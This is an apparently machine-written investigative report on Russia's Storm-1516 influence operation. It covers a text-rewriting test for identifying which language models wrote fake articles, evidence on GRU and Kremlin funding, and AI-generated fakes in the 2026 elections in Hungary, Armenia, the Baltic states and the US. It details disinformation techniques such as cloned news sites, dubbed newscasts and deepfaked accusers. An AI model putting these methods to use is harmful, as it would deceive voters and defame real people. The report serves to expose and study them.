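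However, only one article contained the full checklist. Comments in other articles, such as the one about Macron's absence, suggest that the operators probably used similar instructions widely, but they don't show that all 84 sites used the same list. The researchers found the checklist article among those on the Epstein scandal, the only subject area where the fakes did not score lower for objectivity.

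### The rewriting test

Leaks show that a language model was involved but rarely reveal which one. To test Recorded Future's claim about Llama 3, Icard and colleagues used a method called RAIDAR. It is based on the idea that a language model changes AI-written text less than human-written text when rewriting it, because AI-written text already resembles what the model would produce.

The researchers measured the amount of change with this formula:

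score = 1 − lev(t1, t2) / max(|t1|, |t2|)

Here t1 is the original text and t2 is the rewritten one. The term lev(t1, t2) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one text into the other. The denominator is the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

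The sentence "The mayor resigned" has 18 characters, including spaces. If a model rewrites it as "The mayor resigns", it replaces the "e" with an "s" and deletes the "d", so the distance is 2 and the score is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. If the model writes "The mayor has quit", seven characters change and the score falls to 1 − 7/18, or about 0.61. The second version scores lower even though it means almost the same as the original, because the formula compares only characters.

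Icard and colleagues had each of seven models rewrite every article in both collections seven times, with a slightly different prompt each time, and averaged the scores. Recorded Future had named three of the models as suspected sources of the fakes: Dolphin, Lexi and a standard Llama 3.1 model from Meta. Nobody had connected the other four, Mistral, Zephyr, Gemma and Qwen, with the French sites. If a Llama 3 model had written the fakes, the three suspected models should have changed them less than they changed the real journalism.

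All three models changed the fakes less than the real articles, but so did Mistral, from the French company of the same name, and Zephyr, which its developers built from Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the fakes more than the real articles. Mistral produced the largest gap, so anyone using the test to identify a single model would have to choose Mistral.

Icard and colleagues conclude that the result supports Llama 3 and may also point to Mistral-family models. They suggest that the two families share some characteristic that the test detects. This reading is cautious, but the evidence may be even weaker than it implies, because Dolphin and Lexi derive from Llama 3 and Zephyr derives from Mistral, so the five positive results come from only two families. However, two other families didn't show the effect, so the test doesn't flag the fakes for every model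 used to rewrite them.

The effects are also small. Whether an article came from PROPAGIA or the real press explained about 2 percent of the variation in scores, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. The gap between the two sources' scores differed between models, and this difference explained about 3 percent. The researchers' p-values are tiny because, with some 5,000 articles, even a slight difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They don't mean that the test could reliably identify who wrote any one article.

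The test also does not separate AI authorship from other differences between the two collections. For instance, the real articles contain more quotations, which could affect how much a model rewrites them. A more convincing comparison would include French news articles known to have been written by Llama 3 and Mistral, to see whether the test could identify each model's own writing.

The researchers could test only seven models because each needed an average of 95.5 hours on a powerful graphics processor. All seven were fairly small models that anyone can download, so the test can't show whether the operators also used Claude or one of OpenAI's models for some of the articles. The Qwen result doesn't conflict with the Dougan files, where Qwen appears as a chatbot that helped with wording, and Dougan may have used a different version.

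Icard and colleagues think that identifying the exact model would require more distinctive clues, such as the style of its leaked comments. That would depend on the operators continuing to leave those comments in their articles. The researchers point out that an article without such comments could still be AI-written, and that even a simple automatic check for them would remove most of the clearest evidence in their study.

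## Who runs the operation and pays for its AI tools?

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, is the best-documented source of money for Storm-1516. According to leaked documents and the US Treasury, it paid for John Mark Dougan's fake news sites and for an AI server, partly through a Moscow think tank. It is less clear who directs the whole operation. Investigators have also named former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin and officials in Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration. These claims could all be true, because one body may pay for work that another carries out and a third approves.

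Leaked messages are the most useful evidence, because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. A leaker can still leave things out, though. In a sanctions notice, a government commits publicly to a claim but usually omits the proof. Claims by unnamed officials are the hardest to check.

### Prigozhin's former employees

Microsoft's analysts connect Storm-1516 with veterans of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's "troll factory", and NewsGuard says the operation is reportedly "a small but prolific offshoot". Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, the month of Storm-1516's first known story.

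Most of the evidence for this is continuity with Prigozhin's network. Some of the foreign outlets that published Storm-1516's articles had earlier published material for Prigozhin's people. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the Prigozhin-linked body that may produce some of the content, is under EU sanctions, according to Meduza. Bernhard places Alexei Kiristayev, who had worked for Prigozhin's media empire, in the circle around the think tank that Dougan worked for. In 2022 Kiristayev helped Dougan apply for a Russian residence permit.

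Apart from the sanctions on the foundation, researchers inferred these links from shared contacts and methods, not from a leaked order or a record of payment. Experienced propagandists can take their contacts to a new employer, so the Prigozhin connection is better evidence of where the operation got its skills than of who controls it now.

### The think tank and the GRU officer

The nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin co-founded the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a small Moscow organisation run by Valery Korovin. Bernhard reports that Korovin gathers his team every few weeks in a workroom on Bryusov Lane, and that Dougan belongs to the team. Dugin's Eurasian Movement, which wants Russian dominance "from Vladivostok to Lisbon", has its headquarters in the same building.

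The Washington Post published the first detailed evidence about the center's money in October 2024. A European intelligence service had obtained more than 150 Russian documents (Bangor Daily News, 2024) and let the newspaper review them. They showed that a GRU officer had funded Dougan, who had always said he worked independently, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the report. Some of the payments came after his sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems that spring and he needed a replacement.

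That detail is the most direct evidence of who paid for the AI. It also fits Recorded Future's conclusion that the operators moved from OpenAI's models to ones they ran themselves. The documents are limited as evidence, though, because an intelligence service chose what the reporters saw.

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the center over election deepfakes and disinformation. According to Gnida Project, the Treasury said a GRU unit had given the center and its "U.S.-based facilitators" money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 websites. Gnida Project believes the phrase almost certainly refers to Dougan. But he has lived in Russia since 2016, so "U.S.-based" describes him poorly, and the Treasury may have meant other people it didn't name.

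The Treasury described a unit that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare against the West, but did not give its number. The description matches press accounts of GRU Unit 29155. According to Meduza, Ukrainian intelligence says that Unit 29155, under Oleg Kushnir, paid for the group's servers and AI tools, and that an officer called Yuri Khoroshenky coordinates Storm-1516. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in blaming the GRU. Its claim agrees with the American one, but the two governments may have relied on some of the same documents, so the claims may not be independent.

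Khoroshenky also uses the name Khoroshevsky. The Insider reports that he worked under cover as the center's deputy director, which would explain how an intelligence officer could meet and pay its staff without drawing attention. Voxpot's Czech investigation *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy* (2026) notes that the claim that he belongs to Unit 29155 comes mainly from European intelligence services. Correctiv's English report, by Hock, attributes the claim to earlier press reports rather than to the Dougan files.

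In May 2025, VIGINUM could not confirm that Khoroshenky took a direct part in the operation, although it knew of the Washington Post's documents. The heading of that part of its study, which SGDSN published, describes Storm-1516 as "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service. The Dougan files have since made the link between Khoroshenky and the websites much firmer. They don't settle whether he took a direct part in the operation, because an officer can pay for websites without choosing the stories or directing the people who film them.

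The European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025, making him the first American on its list for running influence operations against Western countries, according to Euromaidan Press. Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German reference page, reports that he was sanctioned for receiving Russian support and instructions for influencing elections. AI doesn't appear in that summary, whereas the Treasury treated the AI server as one of the GRU's main purchases. The same month, Germany's government summoned the Russian ambassador over the attempted interference in its election.

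### The Presidential Administration

The evidence for the Kremlin's involvement comes from a different leak. In 2026, journalists and researchers obtained documents and chats from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger. The chats were on a work messaging server whose users included agency employees and Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. Gnida Project thinks somebody captured them from Zakharova's account, which used the name "Kristin Killer".

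Zakharova discussed operations with an unidentified person who used the name "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations. She sent this person reports on two campaigns that Gnida Project had already attributed to Storm-1516. One claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a mansion in Marseille, and the other accused Zelensky of corruption. The report on the second campaign is probably the leaked one about the Burj Khalifa apartment in Dubai.

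Gnida Project is certain that Storm-1516's team wrote the two reports, while RFE/RL treated the Dubai report as the agency's work. If Gnida Project is right, the operators were reporting their results to the Kremlin. If the agency wrote the reports, it was closely following another group's campaign and telling the Kremlin about the results. Either way, a named official in the Presidential Administration received progress reports and passed them on. That is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that she ordered or paid for the stories.

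"Bernays" may have belonged to the GRU. Most of the conversation was about sabotage meant to produce headlines, such as leaving pigs' heads marked "Macron" beside mosques in Paris in September 2025. Other reporting had linked similar stunts to GRU officers. If Gnida Project has identified the contact correctly, Zakharova and military intelligence were discussing Storm-1516's results, and both the Kremlin and the GRU could be involved in the operation.

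One exchange comes close to being an order. Bernays sent a plan to embarrass Norway over an international internet conference in Lillestrøm in June 2025, which Russia had wanted to host. Its suggestions included claims that delegates from developing countries would be kept out because of fears about illegal migration and that the town couldn't house all the visitors. Storm-1516 attacked the conference that month, but with a story about an environmental disaster in a nearby river. Since only the target and timing matched the plan, the operators may have received a goal and been free to invent the scandal themselves.

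Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, is often described as the senior official responsible for this kind of work. The chats that Gnida Project describes involve Zakharova, so his responsibility for Storm-1516 is an inference from his position. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reports that an FBI agent's sworn statement in 2024 placed the Social Design Agency under the Presidential Administration's "direction and control", but that statement does not concern Storm-1516.

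UNITED24 Media's *Leaked Kremlin files expose Russian false flag attacks*, citing the investigative network OCCRP, reports that the leak also contains proposals for 2026, including AI-driven media systems, a database monitoring thousands of social media "opinion leaders", and propaganda sites in several languages. These proposals show that the Kremlin's contractors were planning to spend money on AI, but they are for the agency's own projects and aren't evidence that the Kremlin paid for Storm-1516's tools.

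### The hack of John Mark Dougan

On 10 November 2026 hackers published a large collection of files from Dougan's devices, including his correspondence and his prompts to AI chatbots. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a column by Justin Ling in the Toronto Star, identifies the hackers as a pro-Ukrainian group called BORSCHT. Correctiv and The Insider had seen the data before it was published. An anonymous source gave Correctiv access to it as a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop.

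Correctiv's checks on samples and Dougan's own confirmation to NewsGuard are good reasons to accept the files as genuine. Ling, who had exchanged messages with Dougan for years, also found hundreds of those messages in the collection, going back more than three years. A forger would have had great difficulty inventing them. Somebody could still have altered or removed individual files, particularly since reporters were working with a reconstruction that other people had assembled.

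#### Money

The files confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's work. Hock reports that Khoroshenky, a suspected GRU officer, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. These leaked payment records are the most direct public evidence connecting the GRU's money to the sites.

However, the payment records mostly cover the period before Storm-1516's first known story and before Dougan's network of AI-filled sites grew large. The Washington Post's documents cover the later payments, including those connected with AI. The two leaks fit together well, but the claim that the GRU bought the AI server depends on the 2024 documents, the Treasury and Ukrainian intelligence.

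Dougan himself seems to have received very little money. In July 2022 he needed to show the Russian authorities a bank balance of 165,000 rubles, just under $2,000, to get his residence permit. He didn't have enough, so a friend he called "oligarch Igor" sent him 70,000 rubles. "It's a pity it won't stay there," he joked. The Insider says he also exchanged cryptocurrency for the GRU on a small scale and earned almost nothing from all his work.

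The GRU probably paid the websites' bills but not his living costs, which would explain why a man it was funding couldn't raise $2,000. Renting servers and web addresses for a few dozen sites is fairly cheap, and someone who believes in the cause, or depends on the authorities for his right to stay, may do the work for little or no pay.

#### Orders

Dougan's work for the center goes back to 2021, when it was planning a new foundation and wanted him to handle the website and video streams. In May 2022, Khoroshenky asked him to post two stories about American laboratories. The message is direct evidence that an intelligence officer gave Dougan instructions, though it was a friendly request and came more than a year before Storm-1516. According to The Insider, Unit 29155 had been spreading conspiracy theories about such laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia since 2018.

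Dougan also had a contact in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Raw Story reports that he boasted to this officer about material on biological laboratories that Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had released. The boast doesn't prove that he influenced her. In June 2026 he recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" for his FSB handler.

The FSB and the GRU are separate services and often rivals. Dougan had contact with both, so some of what he did may have been for the FSB or on his own initiative rather than part of a single GRU operation.

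#### AI and the making of fakes

Ling reports that the control panel for Dougan's bulk-publishing program covered 45 fake news sites, on which he had published more than 20,000 articles. Dougan had instructed the AI to write like a person, not a machine. If that is the total number of articles for those sites, he was probably exaggerating when he told Claude that he produced 43,000 a month, unless he had other sites that the panel didn't include.

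NewsGuard also found evidence in the files that he had tried to manipulate AI chatbots, which would give the sites a purpose even if hardly anyone reads them.

Dougan's role in the videos is harder to establish. Gnida Project recognised his voice in the narration of one Storm-1516 campaign and concluded that he was probably still helping to produce content. His voice is decent evidence that he worked on one video, but a narrator may have had no part in writing the script, hiring the actors or generating the faces.

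The files are incomplete, and even a full copy would show only Dougan's view of the operation. Colleagues who made videos would appear if they wrote to him, but the people in the GRU who approved budgets had little reason to do so. The lack of any sign of a video workshop on his devices is therefore weak evidence that none exists, since his job may not have involved one.

### Replies and denials

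For years Dougan denied any ties to the Russian government. When confronted in 2025 about a campaign against Moldova's government, he said he had thought Moldova was "a fictitious country" from a romantic film.

In private, he reacted differently to the Washington Post's October 2024 report. He sent it to all his friends and even to people he barely knew, and said how much he loved the photograph. He also became convinced that a close friend, the former British soldier Mike Jones, had leaked the information, and considered suing him. He would have had no reason to look for a leaker if he thought the report was invented.

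He confirmed that the leak is genuine, which largely undermines his claim to be independent. He could still argue that he believed in what he published and that nobody had to tell him what to say.

Russia's government denies interfering in other countries' elections and has rejected Germany's accusations. VSquare reports that the Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency did not respond to reporters' questions about the leaked chats.

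### Did the operation still need Dougan in 2026?

By early 2026 Dougan was unhappy in Russia and had found other work. From February he ran GNEWS.cz, a Czech site belonging to a young sinologist, and four related sites. He moved them to new servers, built an app and set up automatic translation into eight languages. According to Voxpot, the money came from China. The site translated articles from the state broadcaster China Media Group, and the Chinese embassy in Prague paid it thousands of dollars for banner ads.

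In March, Russia's communications regulator began officially blocking Telegram and tightened restrictions on VPNs, which people use to get around such blocks. Dougan told friends in Moscow that he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up against the censorship. Korovin tried to calm him down, saying it made no sense to move to Russia only to go to prison, which he "could have done" in America.

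Yet Bloomberg found Storm-1516 producing fake stories that quarter at twice the rate of a year earlier. If the operation depended entirely on Dougan, output should have fallen, or at least stopped growing.

Timing explains little of this. He took on the Czech sites in February, so stories from January might have come partly from his earlier work, and the operators could have prepared others in advance. But new material appeared almost daily in late March and early April, well after he started. The growth also began before he found the new job. NewsGuard counted 12 false claims by Storm-1516 about France and Germany in the first half of 2025 and 18 in the second.

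Dougan may have done both jobs. Much of his work was automated, and a program that rewrites articles around the clock doesn't need its author's full attention. Korovin wrote in March that the two would discuss the matter when they met, so Dougan was still in touch with the center. He was also still living in Moscow, although some accounts say he "defected" to China, and in June he was still trying to please the FSB officer with a birthday song.

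He may also be less poor than his complaints suggest. In May the owner of the Czech site and her partner stayed at his house, which had six bedrooms, a Russian bath and a home cinema. The Insider's description of him as broke relies largely on what he wrote to friends, and people who want better pay often exaggerate their hardship. He may still have been short of cash despite having a comfortable house, and he clearly felt that his Russian employers undervalued him.

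There is better evidence that other people had taken over much of the work. Gnida Project considers Dougan one of the group's key contractors from late 2023 until late 2024, when he ran the fake news sites, but found no clear evidence that he ran them from 2025 on. By then the operators usually set up a throwaway site for each story. They built large networks only for major campaigns, such as those around the German and Moldovan elections, for which they set up at least 175 sites.

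Recorded Future partly disagrees, since in September 2025 it still attributed part of the CopyCop network to Dougan. Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative* also partly disagrees, describing him as coordinating GRU-funded servers that run AI models. The control panel in the files covered 45 sites, while Recorded Future counted more than 300 that the operators set up in 2025 alone. This suggests that, unless Dougan had several such panels, he ran only a small part of the network, and either other people or another program ran the rest.

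The doubling was also in the number of fabricated scandals, not articles, and as far as is known, Dougan mainly provided a way to publish and repeat the scandals. If he had spent less time on the operation, the stories would have been slightly harder to spread, but other people could still have made as many.

Dougan probably mattered a great deal in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 the operation could probably manage without most of his time. Correctiv's description of him as the operation's presumed architect may be right about how the system of websites began, but "contractor" seems more accurate for the later period. Reporters Without Borders called him a "propaganda entrepreneur" in a profile published on 30 November 2026, which fits because he offered the same services to Russian and Chinese interests.

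None of the leaked records of GRU payments is from later than 2024, so they don't show how the operation could afford to double its output while one of its most experienced contractors complained about money.

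## How were the fakes used in the elections of 2026?

Storm-1516's operators attacked politicians in Hungary, Armenia and the United States before those countries voted in 2026. That summer they also spread false stories about the Baltic states. In Hungary and Armenia they mixed lurid personal stories with claims about war and foreign control. The use of AI is clearest in the American fakes, which accused Democratic candidates of sexual assault or violence.

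### Hungary

Hungarians voted on 12 April. The operators mainly targeted Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, was trying to unseat Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Bloomberg counted several dozen items aimed at Hungary. Gnida Project dates five different stories about the election to 2–9 April.

The best-known fake story began around 7 April, when the operators claimed that Magyar's former wife, Judit Varga, had published a memoir describing him as a severe alcoholic. The book didn't exist. Its supposed revelations included a sexual act in front of the couple's children and the claim that he had microwaved their puppy. The story appeared on a news site created the day before.

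An invented memoir is a clever choice of evidence because few people can contradict a story about a private marriage, whereas anyone can check a forged contract against a public register. Varga, a former justice minister, was one of the few who could, and quickly denied the story. By then it had spread far enough for Jarosław Kaczyński to repeat it in Poland.

For two of the other stories, the operators copied websites. Around 4 April they used a copy of Tisza's campaign site to claim that Magyar would bring back conscription, so that the party seemed to be announcing an unpopular policy itself. Around 9 April they released a video in the style of a Sky News report, with a link to a counterfeit Sky News site. The video claimed that Magyar had decided to withdraw from the race after JD Vance visited Budapest.

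The remaining two stories were about what would happen if Tisza lost. One claimed that Magyar was planning a coup with the European People's Party, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament. The other claimed that Ukraine would seize the Hungarian government's building, and came with a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers preparing to storm the parliament in Budapest. They could have helped discredit any protests after an Orbán victory.

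A sixth story, nominally about Ukraine, may also have been meant for Hungarian voters. Around 6 April, the operators and the Foundation to Battle Injustice accused Ukraine of dumping toxic waste from rocket and drone production into rivers. They singled out the Tisza, which flows from Ukraine into Hungary and has the same name as Magyar's party.

It is unclear how much of this material the operators made with AI. Gnida Project records what each story claimed and which sites carried it, but not how the operators made the videos. A language model could easily have written the memoir excerpts and translated the articles into Hungarian, but a person could also have done both.

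Magyar's party, Tisza, won the Hungarian election. Nobody knows what the result would have been without the fakes, so Tisza's win doesn't show that they failed. Gnida Project saw no new Storm-1516 stories about Hungary on election day or in the weeks afterwards. The operators may have had nothing ready for a Tisza victory, or they may have moved on to Armenia.

### Armenia

The campaign against Armenia lasted much longer. It began in spring 2025, more than a year before the parliamentary election of 7 June 2026, with attacks on Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and his government. When the government came into conflict with the Armenian Apostolic Church, the operators exploited that too. Later, as relations with Turkey and Azerbaijan improved, they increasingly accused Pashinyan of selling the country to both.

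Bloomberg had counted more than 25 items about Armenia by April. DFRLab, working with the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, examined 45 campaigns from June 2025 to June 2026. DFRLab also cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, that Storm-1516's recent campaigns against Armenia were more extensive than those against any other country.

New stories appeared more often as the vote approached. Gnida Project lists four that started in April and ten in May, six of them between 21 and 28 May.

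Many of the stories exploited fear of Armenia's neighbours. Around 20 April, shortly before the annual remembrance of the Armenian genocide, the operators claimed that Pashinyan had cancelled the commemorations and ordered the genocide museum turned into a general museum of Armenian history. In May they claimed that Armenia would host a Turkish military base staffed by Azerbaijanis, in a deal that Zelensky had supposedly arranged. They also invented a programme to house 600,000 Azerbaijanis along the border, a number equal to about a fifth of Armenia's population.

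Other stories were personal. The operators claimed that Pashinyan had hidden an HIV infection since 2010, citing invented prison records, and that he had sexually assaulted his press secretary. The fabricated video in which he seemed to grope Emmanuel Macron on stage appeared in the same two weeks. The operators also claimed that the election commission had software called "Curtain" that could change the results, a story that would have been useful to anyone who wanted to dispute the outcome.

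The operators matched the supposed source to the story. They put BBC branding on a video claiming that 800 French Foreign Legion soldiers had arrived to protect Pashinyan, and Euronews branding on the one about his press secretary. A claim that he had reshuffled his cabinet to meet European "diversity requirements" appeared on a copy of *PinkNews*, a British LGBTQ+ news site. They forged a screenshot of a Donald Trump post for a story that American aircraft would attack Iran from Armenia, and accounted for the lack of an original by saying he had deleted it soon afterwards.

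The fake HIV story carried CivilNet's branding, and CivilNet reported on it. Armenian fact-checkers examined several other fakes, including the "Curtain" story and the one about the press secretary.

More than half of the stories in DFRLab's study first appeared in established Turkish outlets, whose politics ranged from nationalist to left-wing and Islamist. Accounts on X then cited these reports. DFRLab found no technical links between the outlets and did not establish that they knowingly took part. At least one story was published under the name of a fake journalist, according to Gnida Project. The Turkish outlet *Ulusal* named Aziz Yerganian as the author of a story that Armenia would accept 250,000 Muslim refugees from the European Union.

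#### Signs of machine translation

The best evidence of AI in the Armenian campaign comes from the fake news sites. On three of them, DFRLab found articles in fluent Armenian with occasional Russian words mid-sentence, such as the verbs and qualifiers that Russian journalists use when quoting someone. Some words mixed the two languages, such as the Russian word for "headquarters", which had a correct Armenian grammatical ending in two articles.

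A person who knew enough Armenian to add the right ending would probably know the Armenian word for headquarters. An automatic system translating piece by piece from Russian could make this mistake more easily. DFRLab suspects that such a system was used but has not confirmed it. DFRLab found no similar errors in the mainstream Armenian outlets it checked.

One of these articles also contained stray fragments of English and Chinese. Some language models, particularly Chinese ones, sometimes slip into Chinese while writing in another language. The fragments are consistent with the use of such a model, but they are far too little evidence to identify one.

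#### Who saw the stories

The operators seem to have targeted two audiences. In a sample of 15 campaigns on X, DFRLab found that 91 percent of the 475 posts were in English. Turkish came next, with 12 posts, and Armenian appeared in only two of the campaigns. Of the 224 posts with an identifiable country of origin, 118 came from the United States and only four from Russia.

DFRLab concludes that the operators mainly aimed to change how outsiders saw Armenia, not to influence Armenian voters directly. That reasonably describes the posts on X, but the sample didn't include Facebook, where the operators were buying ads that led to Armenian-language sites. The "Curtain" ad alone received more than 100 comments. The operators had also set up many more Armenian-language sites than they would have needed for an English-speaking audience. They probably used different platforms to reach outsiders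 and Armenian voters.

The 15 campaigns had more than 149.5 million views on X, an average of about 10 million each. A story claiming that Pashinyan would hand over territory had the most, with 24.13 million, followed by the one about Muslim refugees with 15.86 million and one about a ban on a statue of Jesus with 14.93 million.

These posts drew 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views. The stories with the most views did not get the strongest response. A claim that Pashinyan's wife was dating a Muslim man had only about 7 million views but averaged 751 interactions a post, compared with 434 for the territory story. This may be because gossip holds people's attention better than geopolitics does.

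Some of the accounts may have been paid. On 27 May, an X account published a screenshot in which somebody seemed to offer a French user €100 to post a video about Pashinyan. Nobody has confirmed that the offer was real, but the sum is close to the $100 that the administrator of AlphaFox78 admitted taking in 2024.

Storm-1516 was one of several Russian efforts in Armenia. Gnida Project reports that Matryoshka had published several hundred fake videos about the country since autumn 2025, and that the Social Design Agency had built a news site and a clone of Wikipedia for the election. Any effect on Armenian opinion would be very hard to attribute to one of these operations alone.

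### The Baltic states

Between 30 July and 17 August, X accounts previously linked to Storm-1516 spread four false stories meant to weaken confidence in the defences of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Latvia was due to elect a parliament in October, but DFRLab connects the campaign to growing fear within NATO that Russia was preparing to test the alliance.

The accounts used familiar methods, copying the websites and logos of reputable outlets. At least two of the stories began with the same X account, @ROYALMRBADNEWS. This evidence does not show whether the operators used AI.

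A week after the last of these stories, CNN and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the director of the CIA had gone to Moscow to warn Russia against attacking NATO countries. The Baltic leaders said the threat level had not changed. There is no evidence that the fakes were part of military preparation, and the operators could simply have been exploiting a fear already in the news. The campaign does show that they choose targets even when there is no election.

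### The United States

In the last two weeks before the US elections on 3 November, the operators released videos about three Democratic candidates for the Senate: James Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. All three races could decide which party controlled the Senate.

#### The false accusation against James Talarico

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos of a young man speaking to the camera. He claimed that Talarico had been his language arts teacher and had sexually assaulted him in 2012 at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio. Talarico did teach there from 2011 to 2013.

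Lewis is a real former pupil. He told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) by phone the next day that he was not the man in the video, which he called "very bad AI". He said Talarico had been a great teacher who had never behaved inappropriately towards him. He thought somebody had taken the pictures from his Facebook page.

Lead Stories ran both videos through a detection tool from the company Hive, which classified the images as AI-generated with confidence scores of 99.1 and 99.8 percent. It also classified the voice as AI-generated. The man's lips didn't quite match his words, his blinking looked artificial, and his body and the background hardly moved. A video generated from a single photograph could easily look like this, which would fit Lewis's explanation.

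The accusation against Talarico was nearly the same as the one against Tim Walz in 2024, but this time the makers used the former pupil's likeness as well as his name. Hany Farid, now at Dartmouth College, had found no sign of generative AI in the Walz video. He told the Associated Press that AI had probably generated the one about Talarico, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). His different findings on two such similar fakes are good evidence that the operators have replaced some of their actors with software.

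The X account in Lewis's name dated from September, so somebody had prepared it at least a few weeks in advance. The newsletter article *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that 15 automated accounts shared the post at once. A right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it, and by the following day the post had more than 500,000 views. By election day it had more than 1.3 million, according to Shalev's *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (2026).

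On 21 October, Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence. X removed the first post and suspended the account, but copies were still online a week after the video appeared.

#### Dubbed local news

The fake about Sherrod Brown appeared on 26 October and looked like a one-minute report from Cleveland 19, a real television station. It claimed that four former members of Brown's staff had accused him of sexual assault between 2019 and 2024. It also claimed that the women had stayed silent because they feared nobody would believe them, which would explain why there had been no earlier complaint.

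A separate Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) traced the opening seconds to a broadcast from 21 October, in which the presenter Nichole Vrsansky introduced a story about an attack ad in the race for governor. In both versions she begins with almost the same words, about "breaking" news on which the station is "learning more", but the fake then changes the subject to Brown. The time and temperature in the corner of the screen match those in the real broadcast exactly.

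Hive's tool scored a nine-second clip from the start of the fake at 88.4 percent for AI-generated speech. That is lower than the scores for the Talarico videos, possibly because the clip includes the opening words, which could be Vrsansky's own. The video is real footage with a new soundtrack, and Farid called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

The makers also used names and photographs of people who had worked for Brown. One was Haya Akbik, a former intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". She was upset that the video had damaged her reputation and Brown's. The station's website had no such report.

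Lead Stories says that NewsGuard attributed the video to Storm-1516 because of its format and the way it spread. This evidence is circumstantial, but Darren Linvill also found that accounts which shared the recent fakes had shared older Storm-1516 material. @ROYALMRBADNEWS, which had helped start the Baltic campaign, was among the accounts that reposted the Brown video, about seven and a half hours after the first post. X later suspended the account that had posted it first.

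The fake about Troy Jackson also put a synthetic voice over a genuine local newscast, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). The television station said the report was false. Less is publicly known about this video than about the other two, so the attribution to Storm-1516 is weaker.

#### Other AI videos in the same campaign

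The videos of American celebrities that circulated from September came from Matryoshka, a separate operation from Storm-1516, according to *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (Shalev, 2026). Shalev counts 16 of them by mid-September. The makers added cloned voices to real footage. In one video, which carried CNN's logo, the actress Sarah Jessica Parker seemed to tell Democrats not to vote. The messages named Talarico among other candidates.

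American campaigns also made their own deepfakes. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico speaks to the camera, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). By the end of October, Texans could have seen AI videos attacking Talarico from Republicans and from two separate Russian operations.

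This makes official statements hard to interpret. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, said Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Warner named Talarico as a target of AI ads. He could have meant the videos from Storm-1516, Matryoshka or both, so his statement is better evidence of Russian interference in general than of either operation's involvement.

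Intelligence agencies had blamed Russia for the Walz material in 2024, but by the night before the 2026 vote, Shalev could find no statement blaming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the government's cybersecurity agency. Companies, university researchers and fact-checkers made the public attributions.

### What the operators reused and what they changed

The operators made accusations of sexual misconduct in nearly every country they targeted, including against Magyar, Pashinyan, Talarico and Brown. In an April story about Emmanuel Macron, a fictional mother called Sylvie Leroy said he had assaulted her two sons. Such accusations suit this kind of operation because there is often no document to check, and a long silence by the supposed victim doesn't seem suspicious.

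The operators also kept many of the same distributors. Before the Hungarian election, Clemson's researchers identified a group of commercial marketing accounts, many linked to Nigeria or other African countries, that had switched from promoting products to posting about politics and were probably being paid. DFRLab found at least seven of them in the Armenian campaigns. People who are paid per post don't need to know anything about either country, so it is easy to move them from one election to the next.

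The subjects of the political stories varied by country. In Hungary, where the war in neighboring Ukraine was a major issue, the operators wrote about conscription and Ukrainian soldiers. In Armenia, they wrote about Turkey, Azerbaijan, the Church and the genocide. These stories required some knowledge of local politics, though a language model could now supply much of it.

They also changed the outlets they impersonated. An international name such as Sky News or the BBC is recognisable almost anywhere, so it suits a story meant for audiences both inside and outside a country. The American fakes about Brown and Jackson were aimed at voters in a single state, so a local newscast suited them better.

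In the United States, the operators also didn't need the separate sites and Facebook ads they had used in Hungary and Armenia, because a single English video on X could reach both local voters and the rest of the world.

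## How many fakes are there, who sees them, and do they change minds?

Published totals for Storm-1516 range from 44 false claims to more than 190 stories, mainly because researchers chose different subjects, periods and units. The view figures are far larger but less reliable, and nobody has measured how many people the fakes have persuaded.

### Counting the fakes

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total |
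|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM | August 2023 to 5 March 2025 | Storm-1516 operations on any subject | 77 |
| Bloomberg | August 2023 to April 2026 | Storm-1516 stories on any subject | more than 190 |
| NewsGuard | August 2023 to December 2025 | Storm-1516 claims about the war in Ukraine | 44 |
| NewsGuard | January 2025 to February 2026 | Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany | 34 |
| Center for Countering Disinformation | from January 2025 | operations from any Russian source | 191 |

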